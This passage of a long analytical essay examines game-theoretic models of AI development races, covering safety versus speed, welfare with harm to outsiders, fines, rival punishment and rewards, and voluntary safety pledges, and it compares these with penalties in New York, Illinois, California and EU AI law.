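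The loser also keeps something, because a country gets 1 if it wins without a disaster and 1 − W if it loses without one. Here W is the size of the winner's advantage, not the number of rounds. Suppose W is 0.2, the countries are equal and a disaster is worth 0 to both. A country that races alone raises its expected payoff from 0.90 to 0.95 if no disaster follows, so an added disaster risk of about 5% would cancel the gain. In the two-developer race with a speed of 1.5, only a setback probability above 67% deters a lone corner-cutter. Most of the difference between these thresholds comes from what the loser keeps and from how much a small advantage improves the chance of winning.

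*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposal to share extraordinary AI profits more widely, as one way to avoid an arms race. Its effect on the boundaries between the three regions depends on who receives the money. If every winner, safe or unsafe, gives the same share of its prize to the public, all the payoffs in an early race shrink in proportion and the boundaries don't move. With a prize worth 100 per round and a round benefit of 4, the clause would have to take 96% of the prize to make it equal to the round benefit. Paying the runner-up would work differently, because it would reduce what a developer loses by being slower.

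In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the developer that is behind has different incentives from the one in front. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. A disaster, which would permanently end both firms' profits, becomes possible once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold that can rise over time. The paper describes a pattern of behaviour in which the follower always races. The leader races until it is a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up. When the firms are level, both race if they are too far above the threshold and pause otherwise.

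On the original map, a whole industry lies in one zone, so its developers either all need regulation or all do without it. In this pattern, however, the leader may already be pausing while the follower still needs a reason to slow down. Two firms can also stop pausing once they are far enough past the threshold. A likely reason is that each further step adds less to the risk of disaster than the one before, so a firm already in great danger adds little to it by going on. For such firms, a late rule would have to overcome a stronger incentive to race than an early rule would.

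## What counts as socially preferred

Han and colleagues call one outcome better than another when it gives developers a higher average payoff, which they call "social welfare". They write that AI development should benefit developers and interested users in society, but their model includes no payoffs for users, bystanders or taxpayers. The article in The Conversation warns that regulation might reduce the benefits of AI to humanity. The model can't test that concern because it includes only developers' payoffs.

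In an early race at a speed of 1.5, developers who imitate one another end up choosing safety when the probability of a setback is above 0.78. This threshold stays the same whoever else gains or loses, because developers copy one another based on their own payoffs. Safety becomes the better outcome at a lower probability, 0.33, which depends on whose payoffs are counted and over what period.

For developers' own income, it is enough to compare the all-safe and all-unsafe populations. If a share x of developers is safe, the average payoff in the simplified early race is

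x·x + (1 − x)·q(1 + x) = q + (1 − q)x²

This average rises steadily with x when q is below 1 and falls steadily when q is above 1, so no mixed population has a higher average than the better of the two uniform populations.

### Harm to rivals

In Han and colleagues' variant, a setback also removes a fraction γ of a safe rival's payoff. This doesn't move the boundaries of an early race, because the loser has almost no payoff to reduce.

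In a late race, developers live on revenue rather than the prize, so the safe rival does have something to lose. More harmful setbacks then make unsafe development more common. With a round benefit of 4, a safety cost of 1, a speed of 1.5 and no detection, their conditions give these setback probabilities:

| Share of payoff a safe rival loses (γ) | Imitation selects conditional safety above | Imitation selects unconditional safety above | Safety pays developers more above |
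|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

The shared loss lowers the payoff of a safe developer facing an unsafe rival but does not change the rival's. Since imitators compare the two payoffs, a developer looks more successful if its accidents also hurt its competitors.

Judged by developers' average payoff, this is an improvement. At a setback probability of 0.4, an all-safe population earns 1 per round and an all-unsafe one earns 1.2. Imitation selects conditional safety if γ is 0 and unsafe development if γ is 1, so the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.2 when setbacks become more harmful. Han and colleagues conclude that shared risk raises welfare in late races by allowing more beneficial innovation. But the extra harm doesn't lower the average only because it falls on safe rivals, and an all-unsafe population has no safe developers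 to harm.

An accident that discredited a technology would presumably hurt unsafe rivals as well. If setbacks are independent and either developer's setback ruins both when both are unsafe, each unsafe developer keeps its payoff with probability (1 − p_r)² instead of 1 − p_r. In an early race with a speed of 1.5, the setback probability above which safety gives developers a higher payoff then falls from 0.33 to 0.18, and the probability above which imitation selects safety falls from 0.78 to 0.71. Han and colleagues' finding that shared risk makes no difference in early races therefore depends on assuming that unsafe developers are not harmed by each other's accidents.

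### Harm to people outside the race

Let a disaster cost outsiders h for each developer. The unit is what a safe developer earns, and h is an average per round, like the other payoffs. In an early race, an all-safe population produces a total of 1 per developer, and an all-unsafe one produces s(1 − p_r) − h·p_r. Safety is the better outcome when

p_r > (s − 1)/(s + h)

If h is 0, this is the original boundary, 1 − 1/s. When s is 1.5 and h is 10, the boundary falls from 0.33 to about 0.04, while imitation still selects safety only above 0.78. Nearly all of what Han and colleagues call the innovation zone becomes part of the dilemma zone. If each disaster instead does a fixed amount of damage, ten times what a safe developer earns in a whole race, the boundary drops further, to 0.03, because disasters happen more often when races are faster.

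We can also use the risk to calculate how much harm a disaster must do to justify precautions. At a speed of 1.5 and a setback probability of 1%, safety is better if the harm to outsiders is more than about 49 times what a safe developer earns. An accident at a chemical plant or the release of a dangerous drug could easily reach this threshold, since the damage can exceed the profits of the company responsible, but a failed consumer app is unlikely to.

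### Benefits to people outside the race

New technologies also benefit people who don't develop them, and these benefits can favour speed. Suppose that safe development brings outsiders a benefit of g per developer, that the benefit grows in proportion to speed, and that a disaster destroys it. Safety is then better when

p_r > (s − 1)(1 + g) / (s(1 + g) + h)

At a speed of 1.5, the boundary takes these values:

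| Benefit to outsiders (g) | Harm to outsiders (h) | Safety is better above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.05 |

g and h affect the boundary only through the ratio h/(1 + g), which compares the harm to outsiders with the total benefit of safe development to developers and outsiders. If h is 0, the boundary stays at 0.33 however large the benefit to outsiders is. So developers' average payoff gives the right boundary when outsiders gain in proportion to developers and lose only those gains in a disaster.

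The result depends heavily on the assumptions about g. Some benefits are worth about as much late as early, so g may not grow with speed. In that case, safety is better when the probability of disaster is above (s − 1)/(s + g + h), and setting g to 10 lowers that boundary to 0.04 even when h is 0. People who would eventually gain a lot from the technology have more to lose from a disaster than they could gain from haste.

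Other benefits remain after a developer is ruined, as when competitors learn from a bankrupt company's discoveries. If g grows with speed and survives setbacks, and h is 0, unsafe development is better whenever p_r is below (s − 1)(1 + g)/s. At a speed of 1.5, a benefit of 2 is enough to make unsafe development better at any risk short of certain ruin. At risks above 0.78, imitation would then select too much caution. Counting effects on outsiders can therefore strengthen the case for deregulation as well as for regulation.

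### One race or many

Han and colleagues average payoffs per round. If we instead count only the total payoff from one race, two safe developers in an early race get B/2 each, two unsafe ones get (1 − p_r)B/2 each, and an unsafe developer with a safe rival gets (1 − p_r)B. Speed then affects payoffs only by determining who wins.

Safety is now better at any setback probability above zero, so the innovation zone vanishes. If developers also copy according to their total payoff per race, imitation selects safety when the setback probability is above 0.67, at any speed. Restoring the revenue terms and using the full model's example values leaves an innovation zone only below a setback probability of 0.0065, because unsafe developers save the cost of precautions.

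Averaging per round suits races that follow one another without a break. In such races, an unsafe company that finishes each project in two thirds of the time a safe company needs can complete 15 projects while the safe company completes ten. If each project has a 0.1 probability of a setback and the unsafe company recovers every time, it keeps its gains from 13.5 of the 15 on average. But if the first setback closes the company for good, it can expect only 7.1 successes, even if it keeps everything it earned before. The per-round average still describes the industry if a new company immediately replaces each ruined one. It stops being a good measure if a setback can end the whole series of races, for instance because governments ban the technology.

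A single race can also justify some haste, because people value benefits more if they arrive sooner. Let T be the length of a safe race in years and r the annual rate at which the prize loses value with delay. Safety is then better when

p_r > 1 − e^(−rT(1 − 1/s))

Suppose the race takes 60 months with precautions and 40 months without them. If the prize loses 5% of its value a year, saving 20 months justifies a setback probability of up to 8%. To justify the 33% setback probability in Han and colleagues' map, the prize would have to lose about 24% of its value a year. A vaccine might lose value that quickly during an epidemic, but most products wouldn't.

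Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses discounting in this way and separates the value of an earlier arrival from the value of beating a rival. In the main scenario, three laboratories race through a period in which AI increasingly automates AI research. At their racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by 0.083. Discounting and each laboratory's disregard for the others' losses would justify refusing that delay only if it reduced the hazard by 0.0075 or less. The contest for the prize accounts for the difference. If the laboratories all sped up together, none would gain on the others, so most of the pressure to hurry brings them no benefit as a group. However, Gan assumed the racing speed and set the strength of the contest to match it, so the figures show only how much the contest would have to explain if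 laboratories raced at that speed.

### Disasters that nobody can avoid by staying out

With harm to outsiders included, unsafe development can be worse than no development at all. In an early race this happens when h·p_r exceeds s(1 − p_r), or

p_r > s/(s + h)

When speed is 1.5 and h = 10, the boundary is 0.13. Between 0.13 and 0.78, imitation selects a technology race that leaves society worse off than if nobody had entered. This can't happen in Han and colleagues' early race, because a setback there destroys only what a developer has gained.

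In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that companies may race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even when they count a resulting catastrophe among their own losses. In their model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that would harm everyone. With more companies, the industry spends more of a fixed pool of resources on speed, and doom becomes more likely if AGI arrives. When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

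Dziuda explained the reason in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. Doom would affect a company whether or not it had raced, so the company may as well race and hope to win. Suppose, using invented numbers, that success is worth 10 to the winner, every company loses 100 if doom occurs, and the chance of doom is 20%. If rivals will finish anyway, a company that stays out expects to lose 20. If it joins and has a one-in-five chance of being first, the prize adds an expected 1.6, so its expected loss falls to 18.4. With no race, every company would be at zero, which is better for all of them.

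The example assumes that the company's entry doesn't change the chance of doom. If joining raised that chance by more than about 1.6 percentage points, the company would do better to stay out. Whether a shared catastrophe deters racing therefore depends mainly on how much one company's restraint reduces the danger.

In the setting of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe, because a leader that pauses directly reduces the danger to its own profits. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but permanent joint restraint is not. At intermediate risk, firms may either race or restrain themselves, and at high risk unrestricted racing is no longer an equilibrium. According to the paper, firms would restrain themselves more readily if they also considered losses to society.

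By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that firms still race when the potential catastrophe is larger. A larger catastrophe widens what the paper calls the "suicide region", where competition leads firms to deploy a technology as early as possible although they expect a loss. This is probably because a firm bears the catastrophe whether it or its rival deploys first, so a worse catastrophe makes the race more harmful without giving the firm more reason to let its rival win.

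Which policies help depends on the number of companies. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each company more resources always brings the technology sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of companies is above or below a critical value. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because each can put more into both speed and safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make a small industry less safe, while a limit on the number of companies could help.

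Companies that count only their own losses may still prefer a much slower race. In Gan's main scenario, three racing laboratories finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they instead maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. These figures depend on one scenario's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan also says the slower pace isn't a social optimum, because the joint payoff leaves out benefits to consumers and losses beyond the laboratories' own. Including consumer benefits might justify a faster pace, while including outside losses might justify an even slower one.

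Even a small risk that remains despite precautions matters if the possible catastrophe is large enough. If safe developers also had a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, and the harm to outsiders were more than 999 times what a safe developer earns, no development would be better than development in which everyone was safe. For existential risk, we therefore have to compare safe development with no development as well as with unsafe development.

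### When more cooperation lowers welfare

Getting developers to act safely also has a cost, which many evolutionary models ignore when they measure success by how many players cooperate. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) compares the level of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with the total payoff minus the cost of the incentives. Its simulations use populations of 50 players, with payoffs of 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 2 for defecting against a cooperator and −1 for cooperating with a defector.

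In one set of simulations, some cooperators gave up 1 unit of payoff to punish a defector or reward another cooperator. Punishment usually produced more cooperation, but reward produced higher welfare in most cases. When punishers gave up the same amount but took more from defectors, welfare generally fell further. For example, if a punishment takes 3 from the defector, the punisher ends up with −2 and the defector with −1, for a total of −3, compared with 1 without punishment.

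They also studied an institution that funds the incentives. Rewards and punishments of equal cost and impact produced the same amount of cooperation, but welfare was positive over a much wider range of conditions with rewards. The incentive that maximised welfare was often weaker than the one that maximised cooperation. When each unit spent on rewards raised cooperators' payoffs by only 0.7, welfare peaked at a reward of about 1.2, with about half the population cooperating. When each unit spent on punishment lowered defectors' payoffs by 3, welfare peaked at a penalty of about 1.6, with about 80% cooperating.

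Rewards have an advantage partly because of how gains and losses are counted. If two players each pay 1 to give the other 3, both gain 2 on top of the benefit of cooperating, so efficient rewards create wealth even when they change nobody's behaviour. Punishment is counted as destroying whatever the punished player loses. This fits a regulator that closes a factory or withdraws a useful product, but not one that issues a fine, because the government collects the money. The only social losses from a fine are the cost of enforcement and any indirect harm.

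In the technology race, universal safety is therefore socially preferred only if the gain from it exceeds the cost of enforcing it. At a speed of 1.5 and a setback probability of 0.4, enforcement raises developers' average payoff from 0.9 to 1, so it isn't worthwhile if it costs more than 0.1 per developer. If a disaster also lowers outsiders' payoffs by 10 and they get no benefit from the technology, enforcement is worth up to 4.1 per developer.

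## Penalties, rewards and voluntary commitments

A regulator can move a race out of the dilemma zone by changing what developers earn. Keeping a safe industry safe takes a smaller change than converting an unsafe one.

### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a regulator fines unsafe work in an early race. Let f be the expected fine per round, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator imposes it. The unit is B/2W, the prize per round that each of two safe developers earns. An unsafe developer now earns 2q − f against a safe rival and q − f against an unsafe one, while a safe developer still earns 1 and 0. When q is below 1, three results follow:

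- Universal safety is an equilibrium if f > 2q − 1, because a lone corner-cutter then earns less than 1.
- Imitation selects safety if f > (3q − 1)/2, because safety is then risk dominant.
- Universal safety is the only equilibrium if f > q, because an unsafe developer then makes a loss even against another unsafe developer.

The percentages in this table are the expected fine for a whole race as a share of the prize, at a speed of 1.5. An unsafe developer races for W/s rounds, so its expected total fine is fB/2s.

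| Effect of the fine | q = 0.6 | q = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Universal safety is an equilibrium | 0.20 (7%) | No fine needed |
| Imitation selects safety | 0.40 (13%) | 0.175 (6%) |
| Universal safety is the only equilibrium | 0.60 (20%) | 0.45 (15%) |

A fine just large enough for imitation to select safety is a poor target if the industry is already unsafe, because chance must still carry the share of safe developers past a tipping point. With q at 0.6, 100 developers and β = 0.1, a fine of 0.41 makes safety the selected outcome, but a lone safe developer has less than one chance in 10 billion of converting the others. A regulator who wants results within a few years needs either a fine above q or enough safe developers at the start. With a fine of f, safety spreads once their share exceeds (q − f)/(1 − q).

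A temporary fine is enough when q is 0.45. A fine of 0.5 makes safety spread even when almost no developers are safe. Once more than 82% of developers are safe, the regulator can abolish the fine and safety will continue to spread. When q is 0.6, abolishing the fine would undo the change, since a lone corner-cutter would again earn 1.2 against everyone else's 1. The regulator could lower the fine after the industry became safe, but would have to keep it above 0.2 until the race ended. Even a fine of 0.25 would let unsafe development take over again if more than about 13% of developers tried it.

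Fines below the lowest threshold transfer money without changing behaviour. In an early race, the detection penalty in *To regulate or not* is too small because it does not reduce the prize. With the example values, losing the revenue of every round would cost a developer facing a safe rival only about 0.02 in units of B/2W, a tenth of what is needed at q = 0.6. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) finds a similar threshold in a model of three interacting groups. Weak rewards and penalties lead to the same uncooperative outcome from every starting mix tested, while strong ones lead all three groups to cooperate.

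### A fine that doesn't require knowing the risk

Han and colleagues worry that a regulator who cannot estimate q will suppress useful risk-taking. In a race between two developers, an expected fine of exactly 1 avoids this problem. Unsafe developers then earn 2q − 1 against safe rivals and q − 1 against unsafe ones. Safe developers earn 1 and 0 against the same rivals, which is more if q is below 1 and less if q is above 1. So developers who know their own risk and speed, or who copy successful ones, choose safety exactly when it earns developers as a group more before fines.

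The fine works because it makes a player who cuts corners pay for what they take from a safe rival, which is the rival's half of the prize. With a prize of 10,000 and 100 rounds, the expected fine is 50 per unsafe round. At a speed of 1.5, this adds up to a third of the prize over the whole race.

The regulator still has to know the size of the prize, the length of the race and its own chance of catching violations. Harm to outsiders would justify a higher fine. With more than two competitors, no single fine is right for every mix of safe and unsafe rivals. When q is 1.2, unsafe developers pay 1 in fines and keep 0.2, so some may decide not to enter the race, a choice the model leaves out.

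A harder problem is that developers may be unable to pay a fine. A company that has lost everything in a setback has no money, and neither does one that finished second. Suppose the regulator can take only what an unsafe developer has won, and does so with probability d. Every unsafe payoff is then multiplied by 1 − d, just as it would be if setbacks were more common. If q is 0.6, universal safety becomes an equilibrium when d is above 17%, and imitation selects it when d is above 44%. But universal unsafe development remains an equilibrium unless confiscation is certain, because a small chance of keeping the prize is better than no chance. To rule it out, a regulator would need access to money from outside the race, such as a deposit, compulsory insurance or the assets of a parent company.

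### Fines in current law

Statutes set maximum fines without reference to the prize a company hopes to win, so whether a fine deters depends on the size of that prize. Under New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, the maximum penalty for a large developer of advanced AI is $1 million the first time it breaks the law and $3 million each time after that (New York State Senate, *Section 1427 Violations*, 2026).

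When q is 0.6 and the speed is 1.5, deterring a lone corner-cutter requires an expected fine of one-fifteenth of the prize. A $1 million fine would therefore work only if detection were certain and the prize were below $15 million. If a court counted each of 67 unsafe rounds as a separate violation, the maximum total fine would be $199 million, enough to deter corner-cutting for a prize of almost $3 billion.

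Other states have chosen similar amounts. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* has the same two maximums, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the governor signed it in July 2026. California's limit is $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Legislators in California and New York had considered much larger sums. California's maximum was cut from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and an earlier New York text, in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the final penalties as lower but "still substantial", though they are very small for a company racing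 for billions.

Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may fine a company that provides general-purpose AI models up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is larger. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €300 million. In the same race, a fine of that size would deter a lone corner-cutter if detection were certain and the prize were below €4.5 billion. If the chance of detection were one in four, the prize would have to be below about €1.1 billion. A company with little turnover and a very large potential prize would be the hardest to deter.

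*Article 93* also allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In the race, a withdrawal works like confiscation, and its effect depends on how likely it is and how much of the prize it removes. A company that lost only its European sales would keep the rest of the prize.

The chance of detection depends partly on how many staff the regulator has. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the EU's new enforcement team has 38 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Companies' rivals and employees may notice more than officials do, and the EU's AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways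 for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler also reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began.

The three state laws penalise a developer that fails to publish required documents or report incidents, makes certain prohibited statements, or doesn't comply with its own safety framework. None of them sets a fine for unsafe development as such, so a company that commits to little in its framework can be penalised for few breaches of it. These penalties are therefore more like a penalty for breaking a pledge than the fine on all unsafe work in the calculations above.

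### Punishment by rivals

Developers can also punish each other. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han and colleagues give the examples of reporting a rival's misconduct to the authorities or the media and refusing to collaborate with that rival. They add a strategy called the punisher, who always works safely but slows down any rival that was unsafe in the previous round. Punishing takes effort, so it slows the punisher too. If the punisher gives up speed s_α and the unsafe rival loses speed s_β, then after the first round the punisher moves at 1 − s_α and the rival at s − s_β.

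Take the case where both lose the same amount. The unsafe developer covers s steps in the first round and the remaining W − s steps at its reduced speed, so it finishes after

r = (W − s_α)/(s − s_α)

rounds. It still wins, but its prize is now worth B/r per round instead of sB/W. The punisher is risk dominant over the unsafe developer if

p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r)

With no punishment, r is W/s and the condition is the familiar p_r > 1 − 1/(3s). As s_α approaches s, the race drags on indefinitely and the condition approaches p_r > 1 − 1/s, so that punishers have the advantage throughout the dilemma zone. For a speed of 1.5 and 100 rounds, the thresholds are:

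| Speed each developer loses | Rounds until the unsafe developer wins | Punishers are risk dominant above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 99.5 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 198 | 0.60 |
| 1.4 | 986 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 or more | Never finishes | 0.33 |

Han and colleagues point out that in ordinary social dilemmas, punishment promotes cooperation only if it harms the punisher much less than its target. In a development race, it can help even when it harms both equally. A safe developer with an unsafe rival has already lost the prize, so it gives up almost nothing if punishing the rival slows them both down.

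This result depends on measuring payoffs per round. Equal punishment delays the unsafe developer's prize without reducing it, so a developer that cared about its total winnings from one race would be deterred only if the race stopped. The required sacrifices are also extreme. In the row for a loss of 1, the punisher gives up all its own progress to cut its rival's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. Few companies would do that to a competitor, but they might well complain about it to a regulator, which takes little effort and can do a lot of damage.

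Punishment that slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little can change who wins. The punisher overtakes its rival if its remaining speed, 1 − s_α, is even slightly more than the rival's, s − s_β. Suppose punishing takes 0.3 from the punisher's speed and 1 from the unsafe rival's. The punisher then moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5, and the punisher collects the whole prize after about 142 rounds. The punisher gains from having an unsafe rival, because this prize is worth 70 per round, compared with 50 in a race between two safe developers.

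### Over-regulation and free riding

Such efficient punishment suppresses unsafe development even where it would pay everyone more. Han and colleagues found that it reduced unsafe behaviour in the innovation zone, and they call this over-regulation. The size of the effect follows from their payoffs. With a population of 100, β = 0.1 and a speed of 1.5, adding the efficient punisher to unconditionally safe and unsafe developers gives these shares of time in unsafe development:

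| Setback probability | Zone | Without punishers | With efficient punishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Dilemma | Nearly 100% | About 1% |
| 0.1 | Innovation | Nearly 100% | About 3% |

When the probability of a setback is 0.6, punishment that makes all developers safe raises their average payoff from 31 to 51 per round. At a probability of 0.1, it lowers the average from 69 to 51, or by about a quarter. Punishers do not take the level of risk into account. They prosper because punishing rivals wins them the prize, and a company that sabotaged careful rivals would prosper for the same reason. Han and colleagues note that companies may also have bad reasons to slow competitors, and may do so by cyberattack, but their model allows only safe developers to punish and only unsafe ones to be punished.

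Unsafe development never disappears completely, because the population moves in a cycle. Safe developers who punish unsafe behaviour replace the unsafe developers. Once everyone is safe, there is nobody to punish, so safe developers who would punish earn the same as those who wouldn't, and the non-punishers can take over by chance. Unsafe developers can then enter without being punished, and the cycle starts again.

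The non-punisher is a second-order free rider: it takes safety precautions but leaves enforcement to others. In this model, it gains nothing from this while everyone is safe, so a lone non-punisher has the same 1% chance of taking over as under random copying. A standing cost for punishers, such as staff to monitor competitors, would raise that chance. If this cost were 1 per round, the same as the cost of precautions, the chance would be almost 10%. A public regulator avoids this problem because developers cannot drop enforcement by imitating a neighbour, but the regulator needs its own reasons to enforce the rules.

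### Rewards from rivals

A rewarder always works safely and helps safe rivals to move faster, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. It gives up speed s_α, and its safe rival gains s_β. Two rewarders help each other, so both move at 1 + s_β − s_α. Against an unsafe developer, a rewarder does no better than any other safe developer and gets none of the prize. Han and colleagues show that rewarders are risk dominant over unsafe developers if

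p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s)

Rewards widen the range where safety has the advantage only if they add more speed than they take away. At a speed of 1.5, a reward that takes away 0.5 and adds 1 lowers the threshold from 0.78 to 0.67.

Rewarding is much easier to exploit than punishing. A safe developer who accepts help and gives none moves at speed 2 in this example, while the rewarder moves at 0.5 and loses the whole prize. In units of B/2W, the free rider earns 4, while two rewarders who meet earn 1.5 each. Rewarders can replace unsafe developers, but ordinary safe developers soon replace the rewarders, and in the dilemma zone unsafe developers then replace the safe ones. Rewarders stay rare throughout this cycle, but their brief successes let safe behaviour spread again.

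In the dilemma zone, Han and colleagues found that punishment usually suppressed unsafe behaviour at least as well as rewards did. Rewards did better only when the rewarder gave up a lot and its rival gained much more. In one such case, the rewarder gave up 1.5, its rival gained 3, and the probability of a setback was 0.75. Allowing both punishers and rewarders in the population gave much the same results as allowing punishers alone, because punishers who take rewards without giving any displace the rewarders.

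Unsafe development continued in the innovation zone under rewards, and Han and colleagues count this as an advantage over punishment. They recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and strong penalties when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

However, this comparison keeps the original definition of the innovation zone, which considers only all-safe and all-unsafe populations. Efficient rewards add a better alternative. Two rewarders who each gain 3 and give up 1.5 earn 2.5, while an unsafe population at a speed of 1.5 earns at most 1.5, even with no risk. The industry would then do best if everyone helped each other, but free riding prevents this, so the apparently harmless restraint in the innovation zone leaves the industry short of its best outcome.

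An agreement that requires companies to help one another could solve this. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* mentions consortia that share safety benchmarks across laboratories, and joint red-teaming, in which companies search one another's systems for weaknesses. Free riders would lose their advantage if the results were available only to contributors.

### Pledging before the race

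In their 2022 paper on voluntary commitments, Han and colleagues look for a policy that works without an estimate of risk. Before each race, a developer can offer to commit to safety. The commitment takes effect only if its rival offers too, and sanctions apply only to a developer who then breaks it. Five strategies compete:

| Strategy (label in the paper) | Offers to commit? | If both commit | If there is no commitment |
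|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pledger (AS-in) | Yes | Safe | Unsafe |
| Punishing pledger (PS) | Yes | Safe, and punishes a breach | Unsafe |
| False pledger (AU-in) | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Safe non-pledger (AS-out) | No | – | Safe |
| Open risk-taker (AU-out) | No | – | Unsafe |

Developers may also have to pay a cost in each round for committing. In one version of the model, rivals punish a breach by reducing speed, as before. In another, an outside institution does so, and the model no longer includes pledgers who punish.

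At a speed of 1.5, open risk-takers dominated in the innovation zone, where setback probabilities were low. Pledgers who punished dominated the lower part of the dilemma zone, and safe non-pledgers dominated the rest of it and the compliance zone. Han and colleagues conclude that voluntary commitments are beneficial in every scenario of an early race. The version with an institution gave similar results, but an institution that punished all unsafe work caused over-regulation in the innovation zone.

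### Why open risk-takers go unpunished

The rules exempt open risk-takers because they have made no pledge. This exemption prevents over-regulation. When q is 1.2, two open risk-takers earn 1.2 each and two pledgers who keep their word earn 1 each, so pledging dies out and developers take the profitable risk.

In the dilemma zone, one would expect open risk-takers to exploit the exemption. They can't, because a pledger whose rival refuses to commit is unsafe too. If committing costs nothing, the payoffs are:

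| | Against a pledger | Against an open risk-taker |
|---|---|---|
| Pledger | 1 | q |
| Open risk-taker | q | q |

When q is below 1, a pledger earns as much as an open risk-taker against open risk-takers, and more against other pledgers. Pledging is therefore risk dominant throughout the dilemma zone, and safety can spread without first reaching a tipping share. Unconditional safety is risk dominant only when q is below 1/3.

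Conditional safety fails in an early race because players learn their rival's intentions one round too late. Most of the improvement from pledges comes from revealing those intentions before the race starts, and sanctions matter because they make the pledges believable.

If offering to commit lowers a player's payoff only slightly, pledgers need only a small share of the population to do better than open risk-takers. For example, if q is 0.6 and the offer lowers the payoff by 1 per round, even when the rival refuses, pledgers do better once they make up more than about 5% of the population.

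### What the pledge has to be like

Voluntary commitments lose their advantage without sanctions. A false pledger facing an honest one takes the whole prize and earns 2q, which is more than the 1 it would earn by being honest if q is above 1/2. Han and colleagues found false pledgers in the population when punishment was inefficient. Fining broken pledges changes who is exposed to a penalty, but the fine must meet the same thresholds as a fine on all unsafe work, because a false pledger and an honest one have the same payoffs as an unsafe developer and a safe one. At q = 0.6, it still takes an expected fine of 0.2 to make honesty an equilibrium and more than 0.6 to make it the only one.

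Weak institutions fail for a similar reason. If an institution cuts a false pledger's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, the honest rival overtakes it. If the penalty is only 0.5, both move at speed 1 from the second round, and the false pledger wins by the half step it gained in the first. Cheating an honest pledger is then advantageous whenever the setback probability is below about 0.5. Han and colleagues also found weaker results in the dilemma zone with the smaller penalty.

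Han and colleagues say that legal contracts can enforce such pledges without the extensive legal infrastructure that a windfall-sharing agreement would need. Current law can already enforce some commitments. New York, Illinois and California penalise large developers that depart from their own frameworks, and the European Commission can make the mitigation measures that a provider offers binding. The Commission must also take a provider's commitments into account when it sets a fine. But these are obligations to a government, and they don't release a company from its promise when a competitor refuses to make one, a release that the pledgers in the model rely on. Companies whose public pledges bind them unconditionally are closer to the model's safe non-pledgers, who lose to open risk-takers in most of the dilemma zone.

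Developers must also be able to see a breach soon after it happens. In the model, the honest developer observes its rival's unsafe work and responds in the next round. If punishment takes 0.3 from the honest developer's speed and 1 from the false pledger's, the honest developer can still win a race of 100 steps as long as it discovers the breach within 36 rounds. After that, the false pledger's lead is too large, even though it would need another 30 rounds at full speed to finish. Much safety work happens inside a company, where competitors cannot see it. Illinois's audit requirement, which Latham & Watkins report begins in 2028, could help, but a yearly audit might come too late in a fast race.

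Commitments also work less well in races with more developers. Han and colleagues model agreements between two developers and leave larger agreements to future work. If five developers race and a pledge takes effect only when all five accept it, one refusal makes the whole race unsafe. Developers lose nothing by offering to pledge, but they rarely gain, because even when half the population pledges, the chance that all four of a pledger's rivals do too is only 6%. If the same five companies are the whole industry, offering to commit brings no benefit until all five do.

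The claim that commitments give the best outcome in every zone is also based only on developers' payoffs. Suppose the speed is 1.5, the setback probability is 0.2 and a disaster causes outsiders a loss of 10 per developer, in units of a safe developer's payoff. Unsafe developers earn 1.2 each but cause an expected loss of 2, so society loses 0.8 per developer, whereas it would have gained 1 from safe development. No developer wants to commit, since they all earn more without a commitment, and the exemption for open risk-takers allows the behaviour that causes the harm. Outsiders have no say in whether the pledge takes effect, so protecting them requires a rule that also binds companies that refuse to sign.

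## Regulators and users as players

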